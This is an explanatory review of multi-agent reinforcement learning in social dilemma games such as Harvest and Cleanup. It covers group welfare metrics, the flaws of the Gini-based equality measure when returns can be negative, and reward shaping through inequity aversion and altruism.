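# Scalar and rich feedback for training cooperation in social dilemma games

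## Social dilemma games and the two kinds of feedback

In a social dilemma, each member of a group gains by taking more than a fair share or by leaving shared work to others, but everyone loses if they all do this. A fishing fleet faces a social dilemma when each boat profits from a bigger catch but the combined catch destroys the stock. Villages that share an irrigation canal face one too, because each household wants the water but would rather not help with the yearly maintenance. Artificial intelligence researchers build small computer games with this structure and have software agents play them, partly to model human groups and partly to learn how to make agents that cooperate.

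The agents' feedback is usually a single number, the reward, which in these games mostly counts apples eaten. A researcher can add measures of how evenly earnings are spread across the group, how long the apples last, and how rarely the agents attack one another. Whether these measures help depends a good deal on the game and on when in training the researcher adds them.

### From a single choice to a thousand steps

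The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. In a standard version, each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other player earns 0. A player earns more by defecting whether the other cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0), so two selfish players end up with 1 each.

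Real dilemmas, such as overfishing, rarely come down to one choice. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued that cooperation is a property of a policy, the rule an agent uses to choose actions based on what it observes. They introduced sequential social dilemmas, games in which agents must learn such policies over many steps. In a typical game, the agents move around a grid, see only the squares near them, and play an episode of 1,000 steps. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

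Leibo and colleagues defined the idea for two players. The definition for larger groups comes from Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. They sort policies into two separate sets, cooperating and defecting, and compare the average returns. In a notation a little simpler than theirs, let N be the number of players, C(k) the return of a player who cooperates when k of the others do, and D(k) the return of a player who defects when k of the others cooperate. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

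1. everyone does better when all cooperate than when all defect: C(N−1) > D(0);
2. a cooperator does better among cooperators than alone among defectors: C(N−1) > C(0);
3. at least one temptation to defect exists. Under *fear*, defecting beats cooperating when few others cooperate: D(k) > C(k) for small k. Under *greed*, it does so when most others cooperate: D(k) > C(k) for large k.

A Schelling diagram shows all of this in one picture. The economist Thomas Schelling asked why hockey players went without helmets when most of them would have accepted a rule requiring them. In *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, Schelling (1973) considered people in identical positions, each choosing between the same two options, and drew a payoff curve for each option against the number of others who chose one of them.

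Suppose that five players share a river. Each player who cleans it makes ten more apples grow, which all five divide equally, and gives up four apples' worth of picking time. The two curves then run through these points:

| Others who clean | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return if you clean, C(k) | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Return if you do not, D(k) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The rightmost payoff in the upper row (6) is greater than the leftmost payoff in either row (0 and −2), which satisfies the first two conditions. Each payoff in the lower row is 2 more than the one above it, so fear and greed both hold. A player who stops cleaning gains 2 and lowers the payoff of each of the other four players by 2. Schelling also looked for the smallest coalition that gains by cooperating while everyone else defects. Here that coalition has three players. Each of them earns 2 by cleaning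 instead of 0, and the two players who stay in the orchard earn 6 each.

Measured curves are less regular. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had 120 people play a river-cleaning game in groups of five, and counted anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps of an episode as a cooperator. Cooperators ate 372.2 apples on average when all five cooperated, but a lone defector among four cooperators ate 465.5, so greed was present. Fear was absent, because a lone cooperator ate 150.0 apples, more than the 109.6 that defectors ate when nobody cooperated. The researchers classified people by their behavior rather than assigning them roles, so some of these gaps may reflect skill at the game.

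For artificial agents, researchers usually construct the two sets of policies, cooperators and defectors, themselves. Hughes and colleagues (2018) produced defectors for the river game by removing some agents' ability to clean. In *SocialJax*, a suite of fast versions of these games, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) took cooperators from training runs in which all agents shared a common reward and defectors from runs in which each agent had its own. Whether a game counts as a dilemma therefore depends partly on how the researcher draws the line between the two sets. It also depends on the game's settings. Leibo and colleagues found that their agents did not defect when apples grew back fast enough, because they had no reason to.

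### Harvest, Cleanup and Gathering

Three games recur throughout this literature. In all of them an apple is worth a reward of 1.

In **Harvest**, apples regrow only near other apples. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) described the original version, called the commons game. At every step, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.1 if more than four apples remain within a radius of 2, 0.05 if three or four remain, and 0.01 if one or two remain. If none remain, the apple can't regrow, so a patch that agents strip stays empty for the rest of the episode. The more agents pick in one patch, the sooner they strip it.

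**Cleanup** (some papers write "Clean Up") separates the work from the reward. Apples grow in an orchard, but they grow more slowly as waste builds up in a river some distance away, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. In the 2018 version, waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river. The episode starts with too much waste for apples to grow, so no agent can eat until one cleans the river. An agent at the river cannot pick apples, and the agents who stay in the orchard eat the apples that its cleaning allows to grow.

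In **Gathering**, apples regrow a fixed time after an agent takes them, so overharvesting can't permanently deplete them. Agents can also fire a beam, and two hits remove a rival from play for a set period. Hits earn no reward and only help the shooter by leaving it more apples, so defecting in this game means aggression. Leibo and colleagues found that agents learned to shoot more when apples were scarce or when hits removed a rival for longer.

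Harvest is a dilemma of restraint, in which agents cooperate by leaving an apple on the tree. Cleanup is a dilemma of provision, in which cooperation means doing work that earns the worker nothing directly. Gathering is also a dilemma of restraint, but agents have to refrain from attacking, since heavy picking does no lasting harm. In the Schelling diagrams that Guo and colleagues drew for SocialJax, the temptation to defect came from fear in the open-field version of Harvest and from greed in Cleanup. In that version of Harvest, one defector could do severe damage by taking the last apple of a patch, and an agent did better by cooperating than by defecting only if all the others cooperated. In Cleanup, it took at least three cooperators to get the river clean enough for apples to grow.

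Papers also use different rules for games with the same name, which matters when comparing scores. In Perolat and colleagues' Harvest, the beam removes its target for 25 steps, whereas in the 2018 version the target loses 50 points and the user loses 1. In the 2018 Cleanup, cleaning takes time but loses the agent no points. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) uses a version in which each shot of the cleaning beam deducts 1 point, so an agent that cleans often can finish an episode with a negative return.

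### Why learning from one's own reward tends to fail

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts and receives a reward. The algorithm adjusts the agent's policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In independent learning, the common starting point for these games, each agent learns only from its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment.

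This works for one agent on its own. Perolat and colleagues put a single learner on a small Harvest map, and it learned to pick efficiently without exhausting the apples. It had an incentive to do so because it alone bore the losses from overpicking. But a group of learners on a larger map became skilled enough after about 900 episodes to strip the map each time. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as at the start of training, when they moved at random. The harvest recovered later, but only because the agents had learned to shoot one another out of the game, which left fewer of them picking at any moment.

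An agent that picks an apple keeps all of it but bears only a fraction of the lost regrowth. The loss also comes long after the picking, and learning algorithms are poor at connecting the two. In Cleanup, an agent that happens to try cleaning may also get no apples unless others clean at the same time. And because all the agents are learning at once, a strategy that worked earlier may stop working as the others change their behaviour.

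In SocialJax, agents trained on their own rewards averaged a return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in the open version of Harvest, while agents trained on a common reward reached 970 and 420. A common reward removes the conflict of interest, but it makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its actions helped, because the agent gets the same reward whether it worked or idled.

Language models can fail at these games too, despite knowing a lot about commons and free riders. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, in teams of five copies of the same model. In its extended version of Harvest, every team eventually exhausted the apples. This version was harder than the plain game because the models also had to discover hidden rules about which apples gave the most reward and which regrew fastest. But ignorance of the rules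 cannot be the whole explanation, since the strongest model reasoned explicitly about the dilemma in its notes and its team still exhausted the apples.

### Where a social signal can enter

A researcher who has a measure of how well the group is doing, such as the equality of returns, can put it in three places.

It can go **inside the reward**. The agent then learns from its own reward plus a social term that depends on what the other agents receive. The agents in Hughes and colleagues' 2018 study, for instance, lost reward when their recent earnings differed from those of the others. The learning algorithm is unchanged and still receives a single number, but the agent now learns to maximize the combined reward instead of its own reward alone.

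Feedback can serve as **information for a model that revises its behaviour**. In Gallego's experiments, a language model writes a program that controls all ten agents. After the program plays several episodes, the model gets a report and writes a better version. One form of the report contains the old program and the mean return per agent. The other adds four social metrics (efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace) with a short definition of each. In both cases, the model is told to maximise reward per agent.

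The measure can also stay **in the evaluation**, where only the researchers see it. Perolat and colleagues tracked the same four metrics while rewarding their agents only for apples. SocialJax likewise counts the river tiles that agents clean and the apples they leave standing, because returns give an incomplete picture of behaviour. A measure used this way does not shape the agents' behaviour unless someone uses it to decide which trained agents to keep.

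The human experiment shows the effect of information while the reward for apples stayed the same. In one condition, players had distinct colours and could see how much each of them had recently cleaned. In the other, they were anonymous and could see only their own cleaning. Groups averaged 1,227 points in the first condition and 982 in the second. Hughes and colleagues let their artificial agents observe everyone's recent cleaning, but also reduced an agent's reward for falling behind the group's average, so the agents' results cannot be credited to the information alone.

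### Scalar, rich, sparse and dense

Scalar feedback is one number, usually the reward or the mean return. Rich feedback adds further measures or text to the reward. Gallego calls the first kind "sparse" and the second "dense", which can easily confuse readers who know reinforcement learning. In that field, a sparse reward normally means one that comes rarely, as when a chess program receives only a win or loss signal at the end of the game, and a dense reward means one that comes at almost every step.

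Whether feedback is scalar or rich is independent of how often it arrives. An agent that gets a point for each apple receives scalar feedback, often many times in an episode. Gallego's language model receives feedback once per round of revision under both of his conditions, which differ in how much each report contains. The artificial agents in the reputation study received information that was both rich and frequent, a reading of all five players' recent cleaning at every step.

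The information an agent receives is also separate from its objective, which is the quantity that training or instructions direct it to increase. Feedback can be rich while the objective remains plain reward, as in Gallego's second condition. Conversely, an agent with a fairness term in its reward has a social objective but may still learn from one number. The distinction matters for gaming, which means raising a measure without achieving what it was meant to measure. When equality is part of the reward, training optimizes for it directly, and a group in which everyone earns equally little scores well on it. Showing equality to a language model only as background removes that direct pressure but may leave a weaker one, since a model that reads "1.0 = perfectly equal" next to a score of 0.5 could treat 1.0 as a target, regardless of its instructions.

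## Measuring a group: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

Suppose that four agents eat 40 apples between them in a 100-step episode. The total is the same whether each agent ate ten or one agent ate all 40 while shooting at the other three. Perolat and colleagues argued in 2017 that no single number can adequately describe a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, and introduced four measures: efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace. Researchers still use them. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026), for example, reports all four for twelve agents in Harvest.

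A higher score on these measures often indicates a better outcome, but each formula also gives good scores to some bad outcomes. The equality formula stops working altogether once agents can lose points.

### The four formulas

Let N be the number of agents, T the number of steps in the episode and Rᵢ the return of agent i. The sign Σᵢ means a sum over all agents. For a single episode, in slightly simplified notation:

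- **Efficiency:** U = (Σᵢ Rᵢ) / T
- **Equality:** E = 1 − (Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|) / (2N × Σᵢ Rᵢ)
- **Sustainability:** S = (Σᵢ tᵢ) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i receives a positive reward
- **Peace:** P = (N × T − Σᵢ oᵢ) / T, where oᵢ is the number of steps that agent i spends out of the game after hits from the beam

Perolat and colleagues average efficiency, sustainability and peace over many episodes.

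Efficiency (U, for "utilitarian") is the whole group's reward per step. Both groups above score 40/100 = 0.4. Multiplying efficiency by the number of steps, T, gives the total reward. The best efficiency Gallego reports for Gathering is 4.59, with ten agents and 1,000 steps, which means about 4,590 apples in total, or 459 per agent.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. The double sum adds up the gaps between the returns of every pair of agents, counting each pair twice. For returns of (10, 10, 10, 10) there are no gaps, and equality is 1. For (40, 0, 0, 0) three pairs have a gap of 40, so the double sum is 2 × 3 × 40 = 240. The divisor is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, and equality is 1 − 240/320 = 0.25.

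If no agent's return is negative, the lowest possible equality score for N agents is 1/N, which occurs when one agent takes everything. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) replaces N with N − 1 in the divisor, so a monopoly scores 0. This change matters a good deal in the paper's Cleanup experiments, which train groups of two, because a monopoly there would score 0.5 by the original formula.

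For sustainability, suppose each agent in the first group eats an apple at steps 5, 15, 25 and so on up to 95. Every tᵢ is then 50, so S is also 50. If the group had eaten everything in the first 20 steps, S would be at most 20. The formula does not cover the monopoly, because an agent that never eats has no average collection time. If the monopolist also eats at step 50 on average, S is 50 when the programmer leaves out the agents that never eat and 12.5 when the programmer counts their times as zero.

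Peace is the average number of agents in play, so its maximum is N. The first group, in which nobody shoots, scores 400/100 = 4. If the monopolist hits each of its three rivals twice, and each hit removes its target for 25 steps, the rivals lose 150 steps in total and peace is (400 − 150)/100 = 2.5.

### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

Perolat and colleagues first used the four measures on the twelve learning agents described earlier, whose harvest collapsed and then recovered once they began shooting one another. The researchers divide the training into three phases.

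In the first phase, *naivety*, the agents gradually learned to head for the densest patches. Efficiency was close to its peak. Peace rose because the agents found no use for the beam and stopped firing it. The only bad sign was that sustainability fell steadily throughout, well before the harvest collapsed.

During the *tragedy* phase, from about episode 900 to episode 1,500, sustainability dropped sharply and efficiency followed. At the worst point, the apples were gone for good about halfway through each episode.

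*Maturity* began when agents started fighting over the last apples. An agent that tagged a rival when food was short could eat what the rival would have taken, and agents gradually learned to do this even when food was less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability, with fewer agents picking, rose back to slightly above their starting levels.

To check this explanation, the researchers also trained agents that could not tag. Peace is perfect in that version because no agent can be tagged. Sustainability ended considerably lower because the agents often used up the apples before the episode was over.

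The metrics can therefore conflict, and sustainability can rise for reasons other than restraint. *Gossip Agents* (Wu, 2026) shows that the metrics can also improve together. In its version of Harvest, agents form opinions of the others they see, pass them on to their neighbours, and earn rewards that depend partly on their own reputation. When opinions spread, the group collected more reward and was also more peaceful and sustainable.

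Perolat and colleagues also drew a Schelling diagram for agents late in training, with tagging and not tagging as the two options. Whatever the other agents did, an agent earned more by tagging, so selfish agents would all end up tagging. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag and the rest did, so the best outcome for the group by this measure was neither the most peaceful nor the least peaceful.

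Equality depended on how easily an agent could keep others out. On maps with walled regions, inequality was greater when each region had a single entrance than when it had several entrances or no walls, because the first agent to learn to guard a region could keep most of its apples. The researchers also checked whether the same agent came out ahead every time, which the equality score of one episode doesn't measure. The early leader eventually lost its advantage on a map whose regions were equally rich, but the others never caught up on a map with one richer region.

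### Equality when agents can lose points

The Gini coefficient was designed for incomes of zero or more. Returns in the original Harvest meet that condition, but returns in games with fines or a penalty for cleaning may not.

If four agents have returns of (30, 10, −10, −20), the six gaps between them add up to 170, so the double sum is 340. The total return is only 10, which makes the divisor 80, and equality is 1 − 340/80 = −3.25. The score is so extreme mainly because gains and losses nearly cancel. If every agent had earned 20 points more, the gaps would be the same but the total would be 90 and equality would be 0.53, so a change that helped everyone equally would look like a large gain in fairness.

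A negative total is worse because it reverses the scale. Returns of (−10, −20, −10, −20) give a double sum of 80 and a divisor of −480, so equality is about 1.17, which is above the value of 1 for perfect equality. If one agent bears the whole loss of 60 and the others finish at zero, the score rises to 1.75. If the total is exactly zero, the formula is undefined.

Such scores appear in Gallego's Cleanup experiments, where the first programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote had equality scores from −15.9 to 1.00, with an average of −3.06. The model is told along with its scores that negative means "highly unequal", but not that the size of the number depends on how close the group's total is to zero. Averaging makes the scores harder to interpret. A simple reinforcement learner in the same game had an average efficiency of −0.16 and an average equality of 0.20. No single episode could have both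 values, because by the formula a group with a negative total can't score below 1 on equality, but averaging over episodes with totals on both sides of zero can produce them.

Negative returns are also common early in training, even when the final agents do well. In Cleanup, every method that Wei and colleagues tested started below zero, because untrained agents keep firing a beam that deducts 50 points from its target. Hughes and colleagues (2018) used the original formula to plot equality over the whole of training in a game with the same penalty, so the early part of their curve may mean very little.

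Economists have long faced this problem because business income and capital gains can be negative. *The Gini coefficient and the case of negative values* (De Battisti, Porro and Vernizzi, 2019) reviews the usual remedies. The simplest are to drop people with negative incomes or to count their incomes as zero. Both discard the size of the losses, which is the information that matters most here. For example, (30, 10, −10, −20) and (30, 10, −100, −200) get the same score when losses are set to zero.

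Another remedy changes the divisor to keep the Gini coefficient between 0 and 1. Chen, Tsaur and Rhai proposed a version in 1982, and Berrebi and Silber completed it in 1985. *Study of the Wealth Inequality in the Minority Game* used it in simulations with artificial players whose wealth could fall below zero. But Raffinetti, Siletti and Vernizzi showed in *Inequality measures and the issue of negative income* that it can fail to separate very different cases. They compared a group in which nine people each lost 5 and one gained about 45 with a group in which one person lost 45, one gained about 45 and eight had nothing. The older correction gave both groups almost exactly 1, the maximum.

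Their own correction divides by the largest inequality that is possible with the given gains and losses. Let T⁺ be the sum of all positive returns and T⁻ the sum of all losses, written as a positive number. Inequality is greatest when one agent has all the gains and another has all the losses, and the double sum is then 2(N − 1)(T⁺ + T⁻). Using that as the divisor gives the two groups of ten people inequality scores of 0.56 and 1. It also works when the total is zero or negative. Subtracting the corrected coefficient from 1 turns it into an equality score:

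| Returns | Original equality | Corrected equality |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 40, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 30, 10, −10, −20 | −3.25 | 0.19 |
| −10, −20, −10, −20 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| −60, 0, 0, 0 | 1.75 | 0 |
| 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

The corrected column is a clear improvement, but the third and last rows show a fault. If the two agents with gains in (30, 10, −10, −20) give up 30 points to cover the other two agents' losses, the result is (10, 0, 0, 0). Points have moved only from richer agents to poorer ones, which any sensible measure should count as more equal, yet corrected equality falls from 0.19 to 0. The original formula correctly rises, from −3.25 to 0.25. De Battisti and colleagues work out when this fault occurs. They recommend reporting the corrected coefficient alongside the ordinary one and warn against using it to compare groups whose ratios of losses to gains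 differ. In Cleanup that ratio can change with every new policy, so a corrected score is safer for describing one group than for ranking many.

Their rules of thumb allow researchers to drop negative values that make up less than 1 per cent of the data and to set them to zero if they make up between 1 and 5 per cent. In a group of ten agents, a single negative return is 10 per cent of the data, so neither rule applies.

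Even a formula without these faults would measure only how evenly the agents fared. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026), an automatic prompt optimizer sometimes led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write a Cleanup program under which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was 1.00 and efficiency was −2.87, or an average loss of 287 points per agent. The equality score is correct because the agents were equally badly off, but a system trained to raise equality can drift towards such outcomes.

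### Late apples and idle beams

The sustainability measure rests on the assumption that agents still collecting apples late in the episode must have looked after the supply. This is reasonable in Harvest but not in Gathering, where agents cannot permanently deplete the apples.

In Gallego's results for Gathering, the highest sustainability score, 508, went to a Q-learner, a basic reinforcement learner that stores its estimates in a table. Its efficiency was 0.77, about a sixth of the best value, 4.59. The most efficient policies had a sustainability of about 503. Agents that collect at any constant rate through 1,000 steps score about 500, so the Q-learner's 508 means only that it did slightly more of its collecting in the second half. Low scores are just as hard to interpret. Claude's first programs for Gathering averaged 299, which can't mean that the apples ran out.

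Even in Harvest, the formula gives a higher score for later collection, whether or not any apples survive. A group that left the orchard alone until step 900 and then stripped it bare would score above 900. In the 2018 version of Cleanup, no apples grow until somebody has cleaned the river, so starting to clean late raises a group's average collection time. The formula also gives every agent's average the same weight, however many apples the agent ate. If one agent eats 39 apples around step 20 and another eats a single apple at step 100, sustainability for the pair is 60.

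Peace has a different weakness, because it measures how many agents are out of play regardless of why. In another of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a small territory, drove the others away and generally kept the apples inside healthy, while the other eleven exhausted most of the rest of the map. One could call this theft of common land or protection of the only patch that anyone was managing well, but the effect on the peace score is the same. It would also be the same if the agent had fired only at agents about to take the last apple of a patch.

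The count also omits aggression that does not remove anyone. A shot that misses leaves peace unchanged, and an agent that fires constantly counts as peaceful as long as nobody hits it. The 2018 games replaced the time-out beam with a fine, so peace as Perolat and colleagues defined it would have stayed at its maximum however many fines the agents imposed. Hughes and colleagues did not report peace. In their paper, P stands for the number of waste cells cleaned, so readers comparing tables could mistake it for peace.

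In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, a rival method called MATE scored higher on peace than the paper's own method, DRIVE, under three of the four schedules for changing the rewards. The peace scores alone don't show whether this counts against DRIVE, because they don't record whom its agents tagged or what the targets were doing at the time.

### What to report beside the four numbers

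The most useful addition is every agent's return, sorted from lowest to highest. A list of ten returns fits on one line, and readers can use it to calculate whichever inequality measure they prefer and to see at once whether any agent finished below zero.

Papers should report the lowest individual return separately, because efficiency and equality don't show how the worst-off agent fared. When Gallego had an AI agent improve the policy-writing system for efficiency alone, the resulting Cleanup programs averaged an efficiency of 3.20 and an equality of 0.55. The average return was 320 points per agent, but the worst-off agent lost 211. Gallego reports the minimum next to efficiency and equality, and also uses it as an objective, known as maximin. A paper should state whether it takes the minimum within each episode or averages each agent's returns first. If two agents swap returns of 0 and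 20 points from one episode to the next, the minimum is 0 by the first method and 10 by the second.

Readers also need to know what happened to the resource itself, which sustainability measures only indirectly. In Harvest, a researcher can count the apples left at the end, as SocialJax does, or plot the group's reward at each step of an episode. When Wei and colleagues plotted reward this way, the line was almost straight for agents trained with their method. It tailed off for the comparison agents, which had hardly any apples left by the end. Where agents can fine one another, researchers should report apples eaten separately from points earned. Some of the agents in Hughes and colleagues' 2018 study kept Harvest productive by fining others, but the fines used up a large part of the group's gains, so efficiency alone would have made the orchard look less productive than it was.

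In Cleanup the resource is the river, and its state depends on which agents clean it. Wei and colleagues measure the share of time that agents spend cleaning and apply their equality formula to that labour instead of to returns. When they trained two agents to dislike unequal rewards, equality of returns averaged 0.60 but equality of labour only 0.22. The agent that cleaned less mostly evened out the returns by leaving apples for its partner. Language models can also split the work unevenly. Guo and colleagues found in 2026 that discovering the hidden rules of their extended Cleanup often raised a team's returns, while fewer and fewer of its members did the cleaning.

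## Adding fairness or altruism to the reward

To improve a group's equality or sustainability, a researcher can add a social term to each agent's reward at every step. The agent still learns from one number. If it eats an apple worth 1 and the social term is −0.4, the learning algorithm receives 0.6.

Reward terms based on envy, guilt and altruism have each produced more cooperation than selfish rewards in some games, and researchers have since trained language models on similar moral rewards. But most of these terms have also led to outcomes their designers did not want, such as a few agents eating nearly everything in a group of altruists.

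### Envy and guilt

The best-known formula comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in laboratory games often care about fairness as well as money. If player i receives rᵢ in a group of N, the player's utility is:

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The term with α lowers utility when others have more than player i, and the term with β lowers it when they have less. Hughes and colleagues, who brought the formula into reinforcement learning in 2018, loosely call the two terms envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β for most people, because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

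The formula works for games with one payoff per player, but in Harvest or Cleanup the agents eat at different moments. An agent that eats an apple at step 50 is briefly ahead of a neighbour that ate at step 49, although the two are doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare smoothed rewards, which work like a fading memory of recent earnings. With eⱼ as agent j's smoothed reward:

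new eⱼ = γλ × old eⱼ + rⱼ

γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less, and λ sets how fast past rewards fade from the smoothed reward. The agent's reward at each step still includes its own rᵢ, but the envy and guilt terms use the gaps between smoothed rewards. Each agent can also observe everyone's smoothed reward.

Suppose γλ is 0.9 and five agents, A to E, have smoothed rewards of 10, 5, 5, 0 and 0. A, B and C have been picking apples while D and E cleaned the river. A now eats an apple and nobody else eats. A's smoothed reward becomes 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10, those of B and C fall to 4.5, and D and E stay at 0. A is ahead of the others by 5.5, 5.5, 10 and 10, a total of 31. With β = 0.05, A's guilt penalty is 0.05 × 31/4, or about 0.39, so its reward for the apple is 0.61 instead of 1.

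D's smoothed reward trails A's by 10 and B's and C's by 4.5 each. If D is envious, with α = 5, it loses 5 × 19/4 = 23.75 in this step. Suppose D fires the beam at A in the same step, so that D loses 1 point and A loses 50. A's smoothed reward drops to −40, so D is no longer penalized for trailing A. D's own smoothed reward drops to −1, so it now trails B and C by 5.5 each and E by 1. D's reward for the step is −1 − 5 × 12/4 = −16, which is 7.75 better than if it had not fired, even though the group lost 51 points.

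The guilt penalty looks small next to these numbers, but it applies at every step until the memory fades. With γλ = 0.9, an agent that stays ahead of everyone loses 0.05 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.5 in total for each apple it eats. If γλ were above 0.95, the total penalty would exceed the apple's reward of 1.

### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with guilt or envy and compared them with selfish learners, which did poorly in both games. They got their strongest results with the values used above, α = 5 and β = 0.05.

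In Cleanup, groups of five guilty agents settled into having two agents consistently clean large amounts of waste, and they earned a much higher total reward than groups of selfish agents. Envy did not help in this game. In Harvest, guilt brought only a small improvement even when all five agents had it, but a single envious agent among five was enough to keep the apples growing. It fined the agents that picked too much, although the fines, at 51 points each, wiped out much of the reward from the harvest.

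The researchers attribute the difference to how easily an agent can learn to reduce the penalty. A guilty agent in Cleanup soon learns by trial and error that cleaning shrinks the penalty fastest, because it makes apples grow for the others to eat. In Harvest, the agent would have to leave apples on the tree. Whether this narrows the gap depends on where the remaining apples are and who is near them, which changes from moment to moment, so guilt is a noisy signal. A fine gives a clear signal in Harvest because it hits an agent when and where it overpicks. In Cleanup, a fine may stop an agent from idling in the orchard but gives it no particular reason to clean.

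When the researchers delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup or the envy penalty in Harvest, the benefit disappeared. This supports their view that the penalties help partly by giving agents early feedback, since a gap in earnings appears long before the harm from overpicking or idling.

In the five-player river example from the introduction, guilt can motivate a player to clean only if others are cleaning. Cleaning costs a player four apples and gives each of the five players two. A player who stays in the orchard while k others clean earns 2k, which is 4 more than each cleaner earns. Guilt lowers this to 2k − βk under Fehr and Schmidt's formula. A player who cleans alongside the same k others earns 2k − 2 and feels no guilt, because nobody earns less. So a guilty player cleans only if βk is greater than 2. When nobody else cleans, k is zero and there is no guilt, however large β is. Guilt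 can make universal cleaning stable, but universal idleness also remains stable. Hughes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a simple model of short-term payoffs, in which guilt sustains cooperation only once enough agents are cooperating. They argue that early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but defectors in Harvest.

If one of the five players is selfish and β = 0.6, the other four stop cleaning, because each guilty player cleans only if all four others do. If β = 1, the four guilty players keep cleaning and earn 4 each, while the selfish player earns 8. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and note that guilt produced cooperation only when the whole group had it. This limits the use of guilt wherever a designer does not control every agent, including tests in which trained agents meet unfamiliar partners.

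### One reward for everyone

A simpler method is to give every agent the group's total or average reward. This greatly raised returns in SocialJax, but it obscures what each agent contributed.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account of this problem. It describes a football team of two players who learn from the number of goals the team scores. Once one player becomes the better shot, the team does worse on average whenever the other shoots, so the weaker player learns not to shoot and never improves. The paper calls such a player a "lazy agent". In experiments where one central learner controlled both agents, one agent became active and the other did almost nothing, because its attempts to learn hindered the first agent.

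A related problem is that separate learners with a shared reward often receive what Sunehag and colleagues call spurious rewards, which come from something a teammate did out of sight. An agent that happens to be turning in a circle when its teammate eats an apple gets credit for turning. With more agents, more of each agent's reward is unrelated to its own actions.

The remedy is to write the team's expected return as a sum of parts, one for each agent, with each part depending only on what that agent sees and does. The program trains the parts together so that their sum predicts the team's reward. In two-player tasks, this worked better than a central controller or separate learners. It helps the agents learn which actions were useful, but the team's reward is still the same no matter who gets the apples.

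Training agents on their average reward can lead to very unequal outcomes. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, two agents learned Cleanup this way, and in all ten runs one agent cleaned while the other picked apples. Together they earned 50 per cent more than selfish agents, but nearly all of the reward went to the picker. This inequality may not matter if the agents are robots owned by one company, but it would if each agent acted for a different person.

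Hughes and colleagues had other reasons for avoiding group reward. They wanted to study how cooperation arises among individuals with their own interests, and a common reward gives every agent the same interest. They also noted that agents may not have access to one another's rewards, for privacy reasons, for instance, though inequity aversion needs the same information. Finally, they expected agents trained on group reward to adapt too closely to their particular teammates.

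### How much altruism is enough

Weighted altruism falls between pure selfishness and a common reward. An agent's reward is its own plus a fraction *a* of what the others receive. In the river game, a player who cleans loses 2 points overall and gives the other four players 2 each, so cleaning changes an altruist's utility by 8*a* − 2. The altruist gains by cleaning whenever *a* is above 1/4, no matter how many others clean. Altruism of this strength therefore removes the bad equilibrium, which guilt could not do at any strength. However, a lone altruist who cleans while the other four do not finishes with −2 points, while they get 2 each.

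Researchers have worked out such thresholds for several games. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each of n agents keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. A game's self-interest level is the largest s at which all agents still prefer to cooperate. It lies between 1/n, where all rewards are split equally, and 1, where no sharing is necessary. In the river game it is 1/2, so the dilemma disappears if players keep half of their own rewards and share the rest.

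*Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026) applies weighted altruism to the two-player prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs from the introduction (4, 3, 1 and 0), a player who values the other's points at more than a third of its own does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) instead adds up the logarithms of the payoffs, so a gain counts for more when a player has little. Logarithms require payoffs above zero, so this example adds one point to each payoff. Mutual cooperation then becomes an equilibrium at an altruism weight of 0.16, but mutual defection also remains an equilibrium until the weight reaches about 0.76. Between those weights, the players could end up in either equilibrium.

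Altruism can also help when cooperation is already an equilibrium but the agents fail to reach it. In a Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, so each may play safe and catch a hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, showed that giving one agent a stake in its partners' rewards makes the group more likely to learn to cooperate. That agent can also earn more of its own original reward, so a designer who controls only one member of a group could have a selfish reason to make it altruistic.

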